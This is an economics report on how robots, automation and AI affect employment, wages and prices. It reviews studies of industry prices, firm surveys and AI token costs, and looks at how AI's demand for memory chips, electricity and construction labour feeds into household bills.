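Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017), in *Robots and Jobs*, studied how robots affected workers by comparing places rather than industries. They divided the United States into 722 commuting zones, areas where people live and work, and calculated each zone's exposure to robots between 1990 and 2007. For example, if a tenth of a zone's workers make cars, and car makers nationwide install 10 robots per thousand workers, the zone's exposure from cars is 1 robot per thousand workers. To separate the effect of robots from the effects of other changes in American industries, they predicted American robot use from robot adoption in the same industries in Europe.

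Robot use nationwide rose by about one per thousand workers over the period. Relative to a zone with no exposure to robots, the employment rate in a zone with average exposure fell by 0.37 percentage points, or about six jobs per robot, and the average wage fell by 0.73 percent, or 22 cents on a $30 hourly wage. An MIT Sloan summary gives slightly larger effects of 0.39 percentage points and 0.77 percent.

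Comparisons between places cannot show the effect on the whole country, because robots in Michigan make cars cheaper in Texas, and Texans can spend the saving on other things. Acemoglu and Restrepo account for this with a model of trade between the zones. Under their preferred assumptions, one more robot per thousand workers lowers wages nationally by about 0.5 percent, so cheaper goods and the extra demand they create offset roughly a third of the loss. If they count only the job losses in the industries that use the most robots, wages fall by 0.25 percent. Unlike the local estimates, the national ones depend on the model.

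The local estimates have held up to several checks. The most exposed zones were not already declining between 1970 and 1990, and the results change little after controlling for Chinese and Mexican imports, offshoring, or the decline of routine office work. Firms may have adopted other technologies along with the robots, in which case the estimates cover the combined effect.

The economists Philippe Aghion, Céline Antonin, Simon Bunel and Xavier Jaravel studied automation using detailed records of French manufacturers from 1994 to 2015. An early version of their work, *What Are the Labor and Product Market Effects of Automation?*, found that employment rose with automation at every level from the plant to the industry, even for unskilled workers. A 1 percent increase in automation raised employment by about 0.28 percent. The paper followed plants and firms before and after they invested in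 automation. It also used productivity improvements at foreign makers of industrial equipment, which gave French firms that already bought from those makers a reason to automate that was unrelated to their own sales.

Sales and profits rose and consumer prices fell. ITIF (2020), a think tank, reports that each dollar spent on automation raised sales by 37 cents and profits by 78 cents and lowered prices by 5 cents. The paper measures employment as an elasticity, so these figures are more likely to be elasticities than dollar amounts, meaning that 1 percent more automation raised sales by 0.37 percent and profits by 0.78 percent and lowered prices by 0.05 percent.

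On that reading, owners gained more than customers. Suppose a firm with sales of €100 million and profits of €10 million automates 10 percent more. Its profit rises by about €780,000, and its customers save about €500,000 on the same purchases. Part of the extra profit may just be the return owners need on the new machines, so the true split is probably closer to even. The later version, *Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2023), found that wages and wage inequality did not change.

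It also found that industry employment rose only where French producers competed with imports. A French firm that cuts its price a little can take many customers from a foreign rival and then needs more staff, so the extra French jobs were partly jobs that other countries lost. The Cato Institute's *What Are the Labor and Product Market Effects of Automation?*, a summary of the early version by the same researchers, presents the results more optimistically, as evidence that workers, consumers and owners can share the gains broadly.

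The French researchers also ran a test closer to the American one. *The local labor market effects of modern manufacturing capital* (2023) found that commuting zones that invested more in modern equipment gained both jobs and higher wages. The results may differ because Acemoglu and Restrepo studied only robots, while the French measure covers many kinds of equipment, some of which probably helps workers instead of replacing them. French manufacturers may also have taken more business from abroad. Both results can be right, and together they suggest that whether local workers gain depends largely on how much demand grows when prices fall.

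### What sets the pace, and where AI differs

British wages caught up after capital did, and nineteenth-century capital was durable. Allen estimates that it lost 2.4 percent of its value a year, so £2.40 of annual investment maintained £100 of buildings and machines, and anything more added to the stock. AI servers that last three to six years need roughly $17 to $33 of replacement investment a year for every $100 of servers. Companies are investing in AI far more quickly than Britain invested in machinery, but much of the money will go to replacing chips. If Allen's mechanism applies, capital could still take a long time to become plentiful, and profits for owners of the scarce equipment would stay high until then.

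AI should spread faster than steam did. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. According to Crafts, steam added about 0.02 percentage points a year to British productivity growth between 1800 and 1830, and its contribution peaked at about 0.4 points between 1850 and 1870. Engines were expensive to run and engineers were still learning how they worked, whereas AI reaches its users through computers they already own. Early adopters may therefore have fewer years to keep most of their savings before competitors adopt the same tools, and prices would then fall sooner. But faster adoption is bad for the workers AI replaces. Handloom weavers' wages took 25 years to fall from their highest level to their lowest, and many weavers could finish their careers in that time.

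Foreign competition helped French firms turn lower costs into more sales and more jobs. Many of the services that AI makes cheaper, such as preparing an American tax return or handling a local court case, face little competition from abroad. Their providers have less to gain by cutting prices, and if demand for tax returns hardly grows as prices fall, tax preparation firms will need fewer people. The pressure to cut prices would have to come from other local firms, or from software that customers can use themselves, rather than from imports as it did in France.

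Displaced workers also need new jobs to move into. Crafts notes that lower-middle-class families grew from 8.6 percent of all British families in 1798 to 15.4 percent in 1846 because the economy created new kinds of work while machines took over old ones. In Germany, a study cited by Bekhtiar and colleagues found that growth in service jobs fully offset the manufacturing jobs lost to robots. AI is most capable at the kind of service work that absorbed those workers, so people it displaces may have to move into jobs that require physical presence or into tasks that do not yet exist.

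## Prices in industries that use AI

Bekhtiar and colleagues tested whether robots lowered prices by comparing industries that installed many of them with industries that installed few. Of four studies that make similar comparisons for AI, three found that prices rose more slowly in industries where AI matters most, and one found that they rose faster. All four cover the inflation that followed the pandemic, which hit some industries much harder than others and probably explains more of the results than AI does.

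### Slower price growth among heavy users

Highfill and Samuels (2026) compared 61 private American industries in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, grouping them as they did in their work on productivity. Eleven industries belong to the sectors in the top quarter for AI use in 2022, and the other 50 form the comparison group.

In industries where firms used AI heavily, output prices rose 1.2 percent a year up to 2021 and 2.3 percent a year in 2022–2023, an increase of 1.1 points. In other industries, they rose 2.2 percent a year and then 5.6 percent, an increase of 3.4 points. The estimated effect is the difference between these two increases, 2.3 points a year, with a standard error of 0.6.

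In these accounts, an industry's price growth equals the combined contributions of labor, capital and purchased inputs, minus growth in total factor productivity. The averages that Highfill and Samuels publish are enough to divide the difference in price growth between the two groups into these components.

| Change in annual price growth from 1997–2021 to 2022–2023, in percentage points | AI-intensive industries | Other industries | Difference |
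|---|---|---|---|
| Output price | +1.1 | +3.4 | −2.3 |
| From labor costs | −0.1 | +1.0 | −1.1 |
| From capital income | +1.9 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| From purchased inputs | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| From productivity (faster growth lowers prices) | −1.2 | +0.9 | −2.1 |

(The rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.) Capital income is what a firm has left after paying its workers and suppliers, so it includes profit. Taken at face value, the last column means that buyers received all the gains from the extra productivity, while owners gained about as much as workers lost. The cost data also suggest a shift from workers to owners. The annual change in labor's share of total costs was 1.1 points lower in AI-intensive industries than elsewhere, and the change in capital's share was 0.8 points higher. The estimate for capital income's effect on prices is too imprecise to rule out zero.

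Much of the difference comes from wage increases and falling productivity in the industries that used little AI, and AI is unlikely to have caused either. Workers without a college degree account for nearly two-thirds of the labor row. After the pandemic, employers such as restaurants and warehouses had to raise low wages quickly, and AI-intensive industries employ few people in jobs like these. In the productivity row, 0.9 of the 2.1 points come from falling productivity in the industries that used little AI.

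When Highfill and Samuels defined the AI-intensive group by AI use in 2018 instead of 2022, the price gap was almost the same, at 2.4 points. But by the same accounting, productivity then explains only about 0.9 points of it, and most of the rest comes from labor costs. The explanation for the gap therefore depends on which year's AI use defines the group.

Timing is another reason for doubt. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so one of the two "after" years almost entirely predates generative AI, and few American firms used any AI that year. The standard error is also probably too small, because splitting 19 sectors into quarters leaves only four or five in the AI-intensive group.

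Highfill and Samuels say their results do not establish causation. They add that firms might be paying for AI by temporarily holding down wages, on the promise of raises or hiring later. In that case the lower prices might not last.

### Faster price growth in exposed industries

Abo-Zaid (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Inflation*, measured industries' exposure to AI, not their use of it. Each occupation's score is the average importance of four activities (thinking creatively, getting information, processing information and analyzing data) in O*NET, a US government database of what jobs involve. An industry's score depends on its mix of occupations in 2019. Abo-Zaid compared producer prices in the most exposed fifth of industries with those in the least exposed fifth, before and after the fourth quarter of 2022. The comparison covers 165 narrowly defined industries.

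Three statistical methods gave similar estimates of how much higher annual producer price inflation was in the exposed industries after 2022: 0.72 percentage points (standard error 0.28), 0.77 points (0.33) and 1.09 points (0.65). Comparing the most exposed fifth with all other industries gave a gap of 0.5 to 1.0 points. The first two methods hold the previous quarter's inflation constant, so they estimate the effect within a single quarter. If 70 percent of one quarter's inflation gap carried over to the next, a quarterly effect of 0.72 points would build up to a lasting gap of 2.4 points.

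Abo-Zaid's explanation is that firms pay for software, retraining and reorganization before they save anything, and raise prices to cover the cost. This is the effect of the productivity J-curve on prices. Abo-Zaid also estimates that AI has added about 0.2 percentage points a year to economy-wide inflation, mainly through investment.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence of AI's effect on prices than it appears. To try to isolate the part of the price difference that AI caused, the second method multiplies each industry's exposure score by an index of national AI progress. But the exposure score also determines which industries count as exposed, so anything else that set office-based industries apart after 2022 would affect both calculations equally.

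Another check used each industry's mix of occupations in 2007 instead of 2019, which roughly doubled the estimates, to between 1.4 and 2.2 points. Abo-Zaid takes this as a sign that the main estimates are cautious, since industries might already have adjusted to earlier forms of AI by 2019. But a fifteen-year-old job mix should be a worse guide to which industries generative AI affects. Its stronger link to prices suggests that the score reflects some lasting feature of office work rather than AI in particular.

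### Evidence from Europe

*Artificial intelligence and inflation in the EU* (Jakub Borowski, Jarko Fidrmuc and Krystian Jaworski, 2025) studies producer prices in 24 EU countries using Eurostat's 2024 data on the share of firms using AI in each sector. Where that share was 10 percentage points higher, producer price inflation was 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points lower on average. Swedroe summarizes the paper in *AI and Inflation* (2026).

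If the extra 10 percent of firms produce a tenth of the industry's output and other firms don't change their prices, an effect of that size requires the AI users' prices to rise 3 to 6 percentage points a year more slowly. If the AI users are large firms that produce 30 percent of output, their prices need to rise only 1 to 2 points a year more slowly, which is more plausible.

The effect was strongest in services and more clearly significant in the euro area than in the rest of the EU. It did not appear where few firms used AI, which suggests that adoption has to pass some threshold before it affects industry prices. If so, AI is a less likely explanation for the American price gap in 2022–2023, when adoption was still very low.

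In some service sectors in eastern Europe, fewer than 5 percent of firms use AI, and several eastern countries had some of the EU's highest inflation after 2021 because of energy and food prices. Unless the European comparison fully allowed for such differences, it would find lower inflation where AI use is higher even if AI had no effect on prices. Swedroe also reports that manufacturers generally use more AI than service firms, but Eurostat's 2025 data show the highest use in information, communication and professional services, and lower use in manufacturing, according to the Czech National Bank's *AI in European firms*.

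### New firms as a route to lower prices

AI could also lower prices by making it easier to start a business. In the earlier example, four accounting practices that all use AI charge $85.60 for a tax return. If a fifth practice with the same costs opened, the price would fall to $83.33, even though the existing practices' costs had not changed.

*The Macroeconomics of Generative AI* (2026), by Jose Carreño of Oregon State University, combines AI exposure scores for occupations with federal data on new businesses and producer prices, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI May Boost Consumer Benefits Through Increased Entrepreneurship and Competition*. By 2025, start-up activity in highly exposed industries was growing about 9 percentage points faster than pre-pandemic trends implied. Prices in industries with high and low exposure moved together before the pandemic. From about 2021 they rose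 more slowly in the highly exposed industries, and the gap widened in 2025.

Other data support the claim about new firms. *Firm Entry and AI Exposure* (Gallacher 2026) compared applications to start a business in 19 sectors. Between October 2022 and March 2026, monthly applications rose 46 percent in professional services, which has an AI exposure score of 1.7, and 7 percent in construction, which has a score of −1.1. Across all 19 sectors, each additional point of AI exposure was associated with about 15 percentage points more growth. This association has been statistically significant in every month since May 2024.

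Many of these new firms may be too small to affect prices much. Applications that state a date for paying wages fell in most sectors, though generally by less in those more exposed to AI. Gallacher's estimates imply a fall of about 9 percent in a sector as exposed as professional services and about 40 percent in one as exposed as construction. Much of the growth in new firms seems to consist of people working alone. A freelance bookkeeper can still undercut a local practice, but serves far fewer clients than a firm with staff. Carreño, however, also found rapid growth among start-ups that had incorporated and set a payroll date.

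The price gap opened around 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, so AI cannot have started it. The 2025 tariffs are another possible cause of its widening that year, because they raised costs much more for manufacturers and builders than for law firms and software companies, and also protected American manufacturers from foreign competitors.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Measure of AI | Prices and period | Result where AI matters most |
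|---|---|---|---|
| Highfill and Samuels | Share of firms using AI in 2022 | Output prices in 61 US industries, 2022–2023 against 1997–2021 | 2.3 points a year slower |
| Abo-Zaid | Tasks in each industry's jobs | Producer prices in 165 US industries, before and after late 2022 | 0.7 to 1.1 points a year faster |
| Borowski and colleagues | Share of firms using AI in 2024 | Producer prices in 24 EU countries | 0.3 to 0.6 points slower per 10 points of AI use |
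| Carreño | Tasks in each industry's jobs | US producer prices, before the pandemic and since | Slower since about 2021 |

Carreño and Abo-Zaid both used AI exposure and American producer prices but got opposite results, so the difference between exposure and use doesn't seem to explain their disagreement. That difference could still matter when comparing studies that use different measures. An industry can have many jobs that AI could do but few firms that have bought it, so it might bear none of the costs and get none of the savings. *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* (Babina, 2026) argues that different measures of AI capture different things and can lead to different conclusions.

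The choice of years probably matters more. Suppose a bakery and an accounting practice, neither of which uses AI, both raise prices 2 percent a year until 2020. The bakery's costs for flour, energy and low-paid staff then rise sharply, while the practice's costs rise later and more slowly.

| Price growth | Each year to 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | 2% | 6% | 12% | 1% | 1% |
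| Accounting practice | 2% | 3% | 5% | 4% | 3% |

Comparing 2022–2023 with 1997–2021, as Highfill and Samuels did, shows that the practice's price growth sped up by 1.9 points less than the bakery's. Comparing 2023–2024 with 2007–2022, which is close to Abo-Zaid's division, shows that the practice's price growth rose 3.1 points relative to the bakery's, because the bakery's inflation has ended and the practice's has not. Since 2020, the practice's prices have risen 16 percent in total and the bakery's 21 percent. AI therefore seems to lower inflation in the first and third comparisons and raise it in the second.

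Abo-Zaid partly accounts for this by controlling for the prices each industry pays its suppliers, energy prices and a steady trend in each industry, but a steady trend cannot capture a spike. The largest main estimate, 1.09 points, comes from a comparison with the six quarters just before the fourth quarter of 2022, when goods prices were rising fastest.

In Highfill and Samuels's accounts, energy costs explain none of the 2022 price gap between American industries that used little AI and AI-intensive ones, and materials explain only 0.2 points, even though energy and materials had made up 28 percent of the value of output in the first group and only 6 percent in the second. The two groups differed much more in pay and productivity. Energy can still matter indirectly, for example when an oil producer's price and profit jump together, because the accounts then record the change as capital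 income.

Weighting can also affect the answer. Highfill and Samuels count every industry equally because they want to learn what AI does within an industry, not how much it affects the whole economy. With 50 industries in the comparison group, a 50 percent price jump in one industry adds almost a percentage point to the group's average for that year. Across 83 narrower sectors, Gallacher found that the link between AI exposure and new business applications was close to zero when every sector counted equally, but about three times as strong and statistically significant when larger sectors counted for more.

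### What industry comparisons cannot show

None of these studies can establish that AI caused the price differences, because nobody assigned AI to industries at random. Firms in knowledge-intensive industries adopted it first, and those industries also differ from others in wages, energy use, tariff exposure and remote work.

Even a perfect comparison would measure only the gap in price changes between industries. That gap would be zero if AI lowered prices by 1 percent everywhere, or if AI companies' demand for electricity raised every industry's costs and prices equally. Savings also spread between industries. If an accounting practice uses AI and lowers its fees, a client bakery that doesn't use AI has lower costs too. If the bakery then cuts its prices, the gap narrows even though households have gained more.

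Output prices also differ from shop prices, because firms buy much of what AI-intensive industries sell. If AI had caused the whole 2.3-point gap, those industries' prices would have been about 4.5 percent lower after two years. If their services account for $8 of every $100 of consumer goods, as in the earlier example, and the firms that buy them pass on 70 percent of the saving, a household that spends $60,000 a year would save about $150. This is an upper estimate, since much of the gap has other causes.

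All four studies also rely on price indexes that have weaknesses, including the difficulty of adjusting for quality. Highfill and Samuels say that economists need data on each industry's AI spending, and price indexes that adjust for AI's quality, to assess AI's effects directly.

### What firms plan to charge

Surveys avoid some of these problems because economists can ask firms about their own prices and compare firms in the same industry. Two large European surveys suggest opposite conclusions.

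Ropele and Tagliabracci (2026), in *The economic impact of artificial intelligence*, used a Bank of Italy survey of firms with at least 50 employees. In the third quarter of 2024, 11 percent used AI and another 28 percent planned to within two years. Compared with other firms, and with their own earlier answers, the firms using AI expected smaller increases in their own prices. They gave less weight to labor costs, input costs and general inflation as reasons for raising prices. Competitors' prices and demand played no significant part. The firms therefore seem to have expected lower cost pressure rather than fiercer competition.

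Adopting firms also became more productive. Their profits rose while they planned smaller price increases, which suggests that they expected to pass on only part of their savings to customers. Their total employment did not change, but they employed more office staff and fewer manual workers.

The same firms expected general inflation to be about a quarter of a percentage point lower than other firms did over two years, and a third of a point lower over four years. Their expectations for the next six to twelve months did not differ from other firms'. This suggests that they expect AI's savings to arrive slowly.

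*Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, reports on a December 2025 European Central Bank (ECB) survey of about 6,000 firms in 12 euro area countries. Around 70 percent used AI at least a little, but only 7 percent called their use significant. These significant users expected to raise their selling prices over the next year by 0.85 percentage points more than firms that did not use AI. Lighter users planned the same increases as non-users.

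The ECB economists suggest that heavy users may be passing on the cost of AI, selling better products or gaining a stronger position in their markets. Passing on costs is the least convincing explanation. Heavy users did not expect their input costs or wages to rise faster than other firms did, and they were 17 percentage points more likely to expect higher turnover in the next three months. A firm that has to raise prices to cover its costs would usually expect to lose some customers. Better products or market power would explain both answers. Customers gain if the products are better and lose if firms have more market power, but the survey cannot distinguish between the two.

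The two surveys have different results partly because they define AI differently. The Italian survey gave cloud computing and robotics as examples of AI, so some of its "AI users" may have been factories with robot arms, which are more likely to use technology to make the same product more cheaply. In the ECB survey, significant use is most common in information technology, communication and research, and among young firms, where AI is often part of the product. Definitions also affect the measured level of use. Eurostat counted only 13.5 percent of EU firms as AI users in 2024, compared with 70 percent in the ECB survey a year later.

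The Italian result is better evidence of AI's effect than the ECB comparison, although it comes from an earlier period, when AI was weaker. Ropele and Tagliabracci followed the same firms over time, which removes the effect of permanent differences between adopters and other firms. The ECB comparison is between different firms at a single moment. It adjusts for size, sector and country, but a start-up that uses AI heavily may also be growing fast and raising its prices for other reasons.

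Both surveys record the prices firms plan to charge, and a firm that expects to hold its prices down may later find that customers will pay more. Ferrando and colleagues also found no consistent link between AI use and firms' expectations for inflation in the euro area as a whole, except that moderate users expected inflation to be 0.4 percentage points lower over one year and 0.8 points lower over five. Philip Lane of the ECB's Executive Board concludes in *AI and the euro area economy* that AI's overall effects on productivity, employment and inflation are still limited and uncertain.

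### Fees in law, accounting and other services

Fees for professional services are a more direct test because researchers have measured how much time AI saves on the work. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) reviews controlled experiments in accounting, law, translation, customer support, writing and software. AI cut the time to complete a task by 15 percent to more than 50 percent, often with better results.

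These savings are large enough to be noticeable in fees. Before AI, staff time cost the accounting practice $60 on a $100 tax return. If AI could cut the time spent on half of that work by 15 to 50 percent, it would save $4.50 to $15 per return, before the AI supplier's fee. The whole job speeds up by less than the experiments suggest, because they time single tasks and leave out work such as meeting clients and chasing missing documents.

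American price data for tax preparation and legal services show little sign of cuts on that scale. But a practice that planned to raise fees by 8 percent and instead raised them by 4 percent would have passed on some of its savings without lowering its fees.

KPMG pressed its auditor for a share of the savings from AI, but most clients cannot do the same because they cannot see how many hours AI has saved. Many also rarely change accountants or lawyers. New competitors could help these clients even if they know nothing about costs. Monthly applications to start professional services businesses in the United States rose from 53,000 in October 2022 to about 77,000 in March 2026.

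Customer support is different, because customers seldom pay for it separately. When AI answers a bank's phone calls, the saving can reach households only through the bank's other charges or interest rates, which also change for many other reasons. Translation is closer to accounting, since agencies and freelancers charge for each job. But when a client translates a leaflet with a chatbot instead of hiring someone, that job doesn't appear in the fee data.

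*The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) provides more direct evidence on prices from an online marketplace where customers order work from creators. After generative AI arrived, the average price fell, while the number of orders and total revenue rose substantially. Most of the growth came from cheap personal orders rather than expensive commercial ones.

An average price can fall even if no creator charges less for the same work. Suppose a platform handles 10 commercial orders at $200 and 10 personal orders at $50, an average of $125. If personal orders triple and both prices stay the same, the average falls 30 percent, to $87.50. Existing customers save nothing. New customers gain because they are buying something they previously went without, but the drop in the average price does not measure how much they gain. Creators already on the platform kept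 most of the market and received most of the benefit from the extra orders.

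## What households pay for AI and for the inputs it uses

Firms that use AI have to pay for it, so its price limits how much of a saving they can pass on. Households also pay for AI directly, through subscriptions, and indirectly, through higher prices for the memory chips, electricity and construction work that data centers need.

Most firms pay AI companies by the token, but the price per token, the price of a given level of ability and the cost of finishing a task can move in different directions. Suppose the accounting practice's AI tool uses 2 million tokens per tax return at $1 per million, which gives the $2 fee. A year later, the practice can choose between two new models.

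| | Price per million tokens | Tokens per return | Cost per return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's model | $1.00 | 2 million | $2.00 |
| New model, equally good | $0.60 | 2 million | $1.20 |
| New model that also checks its own work | $1.00 | 4 million | $4.00 |

If the practice chooses the model that checks its own work, it pays the same price per token but spends twice as much per return, even though the price of a model as capable as last year's has fallen 40 percent. The practice still gains if the checks save more than four minutes of staff time per return, at $30 an hour.

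### The price per token

Token prices have fallen quickly since the spring of 2026. An index from the data company Silicon Data peaked at $2.07 per million tokens in late May and had fallen 54 percent by late October (Phillips, 2026, *The AI boom has a new complication*). Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, tracks what its customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic. Its index fell 48 percent from a peak of $1.22 in late February. In November, Ramp's economist reported a further 21 percent drop over the previous month (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*), which would put the price at about 50 cents.

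Part of the fall in the average price per token comes from price cuts. OpenAI lowered the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80 percent, according to Roytburg's *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (2026). But the average also falls when customers move to cheaper models. Among Ramp's customers, the most capable models' share of usage fell from about 53 percent in early August to 45 percent in September. If those models cost $1.50 per million tokens and the others 50 cents, that shift alone would lower the average by 8 percent.

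Longer jobs also lower the average price per token. An AI agent that works through a client's file in many steps rereads the same material, and AI companies charge much less for text they have already stored. The average price can therefore fall while the bill for the job rises.

Cheaper tokens have not yet reduced what firms spend on AI. In August and September, Ramp's customers used more tokens but spent about the same, and in October their AI spending rose 1.65 percent. The median firm spent only $16.32 per employee that month, or about 10 cents per hour worked. Even free tokens would barely lower that firm's costs, so any large gain to its customers must come from the work that AI saves. Among the top 1 percent of firms, mostly start-ups in technology, finance and technical services, median spending was $10,200 per employee per month.

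### The price of a given level of ability

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tracks the list prices of models that firms connect to their own software. The matched-model method, which BLS uses for consumer software, shows prices falling about 7 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Zhu also scored each model's ability from its results on public tests, estimated how price varies with ability, and calculated how the price of a given level of ability changed each month. By this measure, prices fell about 40 percent a year, with an uncertainty range of 10 to 59 percent.

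The whole difference comes from new models. The average list price of the models on sale rose slightly, but each generation could do more for a similar price. The matched-model method misses this gain because it compares each model's price only with that same model's earlier price. Half of the index's fall came in two months of 2025, when new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall between January and July 2026. Zhu's index covers list prices and ends before the price cuts of late summer, so it doesn't contradict the recent drop in what Ramp's customers pay.

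The estimated fall in price depends on which tests are used. On six of them, the differences between older and newer models' results suggest that some questions had leaked into training data. Leaving those tests out barely changed the ranking of the models but lowered the estimated fall to about 30 percent a year.

The research group Epoch AI reports a far faster price decline of 13-fold a year, which would cut the cost of a $2 task to 15 cents in twelve months. According to Zhu, the underlying estimate tracks the cheapest way to reach a given level of performance across all models and settings. A firm would get the full benefit only if it kept testing new models, switched as soon as a cheaper one appeared, and never wanted better results than before. Most firms probably get less, because some use the improvement to take on harder work.

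### The cost of a finished task

A model with cheap tokens can be expensive to use if it needs many of them. *MALBO* (2025), a paper about choosing AI models to work in teams, reports that in late 2025 a standard set of tests cost $934 to run with Qwen-3, more than with Claude Sonnet 4.5, although Qwen-3's tokens were cheaper. Conversely, Soto and colleagues note that more capable models may cost more per token but use fewer tokens for the same task.

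Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task by multiplying each model's list price by the tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. The estimates ranged from a large fall to a large rise, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. The token counts came from a single measurement in summer 2026, so the data could not show whether a model's token use had changed. For the accounting practice, the price of a completed task is the most important measure because the practice's marginal cost depends on the cost per return, but it also has the weakest evidence.

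### Subscriptions and software with AI added

Households rarely pay for AI by the token. Egan and colleagues found that nearly all household AI subscriptions cost $30 a month or less. If a subscription stays at $20 a month while token prices halve, the subscriber gains only through better models or higher usage limits. Zhu's index excludes consumer subscriptions, so its 40 percent figure does not measure what these households pay.

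A fixed charge can also hide heavy use. On June 1, 2026, the coding assistant GitHub Copilot switched from charging per request to charging per token. Some users' monthly bills rose more than tenfold, according to *Token烧不动了？*, an article by 叶 on a Chinese financial news site. Chatbot subscribers who use AI for long tasks could face similar increases if suppliers stop absorbing the cost.

Many more households pay for AI through software they already used. Microsoft raised the price of a consumer subscription to Microsoft 365, its office software, by 30 percent in January 2025, its first increase ever, and Adobe soon raised the price of a photography plan by 50 percent (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman*). In August 2025 Intuit raised the price of QuickBooks, its bookkeeping program for small businesses, by 45 percent. Households pay for that increase only if those businesses raise their own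 prices.

Running the AI features probably accounts for only a small part of these increases. Suppose a publisher raises a $10 monthly subscription to $13, and a subscriber asks the new assistant five questions a day, each using 5,000 tokens. Those 750,000 tokens would cost 38 cents for the month at the recent price of about 50 cents per million, or 92 cents at Ramp's February peak. The other $2 or more would pay for development or add to profit.

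### Memory chips and electronics

Samsung and SK Hynix make about 70 percent of the world's DRAM, the working memory in nearly every computer, and most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, according to Soto and colleagues. When the two companies devote more of their factories to AI memory, they have less capacity to make memory for consumer devices. Soto and colleagues suggest watching South Korean export prices for memory as an early sign of the resulting costs to households.

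Goldman Sachs analysts forecast that the average price of computers and of smartphones other than Apple's would rise about 10 percent in 2026, according to Lichtenberg. That would add $80 to an $800 laptop, a large change for products that usually get cheaper. Thomas Carroll of the investment firm Stifel calculated that 2026 was the first year in 65 in which the prices of technology goods rose faster than wages.

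Device makers may not have passed on all their costs yet. In the spring, David Kelly of J.P. Morgan Asset Management said that only some of the increase in memory prices had reached consumers. Device prices could keep rising for a while after memory stops getting more expensive. They should ease once chip makers add capacity, but a household that has to replace a laptop in the meantime pays the higher price whether or not it uses AI.

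### Electricity

Data centers' share of American electricity use rose from 1.9 to 4.4 percent in six years, according to *Certificates without Electrons?* (Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian, 2026). In a wholesale power market, the most expensive plant needed at a given moment usually sets the price for everyone. Extra demand brings costlier plants into use, which raises the price of all the power sold, including the power homes use.

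Golden and his co-authors estimated how AI affects electricity prices by treating the releases of large AI models as a natural experiment. They compared areas near the data centers of companies that released models with similar areas elsewhere, before and after each release, and adjusted for weather and industrial demand. In PJM, the grid that serves all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, wholesale electricity prices rose by up to 25 percent in the most affected zone while the models were active.

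A household's bill rises by a smaller percentage than the wholesale price, because it also covers power lines, billing and other costs. If wholesale power made up half of the bill and the utility passed on the whole increase, a 25 percent rise in the wholesale price would raise the bill by about 13 percent, or $19 on a $150 monthly bill. Few households are likely to have paid that much more, because 25 percent is the largest effect in any zone, it lasted only while the models were active, and many utilities buy power in advance at fixed prices.

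The estimate is uncertain because companies rarely disclose where and when they train models. Golden and colleagues could verify training details for only four models and mostly relied on release dates. The models they studied include GPT-3 and Llama 2, which are small by current standards. Since the effects grew with model size, today's models could have larger effects.

PJM also pays power plants all year to be available when demand peaks. Golden and colleagues cite a rise in the price of this capacity from $30 to $270 per megawatt-day between 2023 and 2024, while data center demand was growing. For a household that uses 3 kilowatts at the peak, the increase is 72 cents a day, or $263 a year, if its supplier passes on the full amount. Data centers caused only part of the increase, because plant closures and changes to PJM's rules also contributed.

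Consumer electricity prices rose 4.6 percent nationally in a year, according to Lichtenberg's May article. That adds about $7 to a $150 monthly bill. The article attributes much of the growth in power output to data centers.

### Construction labor and materials

Data centers also compete with households for contractors. Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026) gives the example of a project that bids up the price of heating and air-conditioning contractors. If a contractor can earn $120 an hour at a data center, a household that used to pay $100 an hour for a repair will have to pay more or wait longer. Homebuilders need the same electricians and equipment, so higher costs could eventually raise the price of new homes and, later, rents.

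Fed governor Lisa Cook has pointed to signs that AI investment is raising the cost of construction labor, and notes that companies have announced about $1.5 trillion of data center plans (Axios). That total overstates the demand for builders because, as Soto and colleagues explain, most of a data center's value is in its equipment. Nobody appears to have measured how much of the increase in labor costs reaches household bills. Construction also differs from memory and power in who receives the money, because when an electrician's rate goes up, the extra that one household pays becomes income for another.

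### Estimates for the whole economy

Manuel Abecasis of Goldman Sachs estimated in May 2026 that AI had added about 0.3 percentage points to core PCE inflation and 0.1 points to core CPI inflation over the previous year, according to Lichtenberg. He expected the same effect over the next 12 months. Based on the PCE estimate, a household that spends $60,000 a year would pay about $180 more a year after the first year and $360 more after the second. Based on the CPI estimate, it would pay about $60 more and then $120 more.

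Goldman's estimate adds up price increases in products that AI affects, mainly electronics and software. Software probably explains most of the gap between the two figures, because it has a much larger weight in the PCE index. Software prices added 0.15 points to PCE inflation in the year to May, which would be half of Goldman's 0.3 points. Goldman acknowledges that the official data do not adjust those prices for quality, so if the new AI features are worth what they cost, its figure could be up to twice the true one.

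The core indexes also exclude energy, so neither figure includes household electricity bills. Goldman expects electricity to add another 0.1 to 0.2 points to overall PCE inflation over the next couple of years. The estimate covers only AI's upward pressure on prices, so it would not include the effect of an accounting practice raising its fees less because AI had cut its costs.

Abo-Zaid, whose comparison of industries found faster price growth in those most exposed to AI, also estimated AI's effect on the whole economy. The method starts with a quarterly index of AI activity, which averages investment in software, research and information-processing equipment, the productive capacity that such investment creates, data center construction, and AI patents. Abo-Zaid then estimated how inflation varied with changes in the index in the same quarter:

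AI's contribution to inflation = estimated coefficient × change in the AI index

The average contribution was 0.20 points a year, or 0.16 points after controlling for energy prices, supply bottlenecks, tariffs and other influences. Although Abo-Zaid's abstract gives the period as 2007 to 2025, the data on data centers begin in 2014, so these figures cover less than 12 years. When the index excludes data centers, it goes back to 2007 and the contribution is only 0.03 to 0.06 points.

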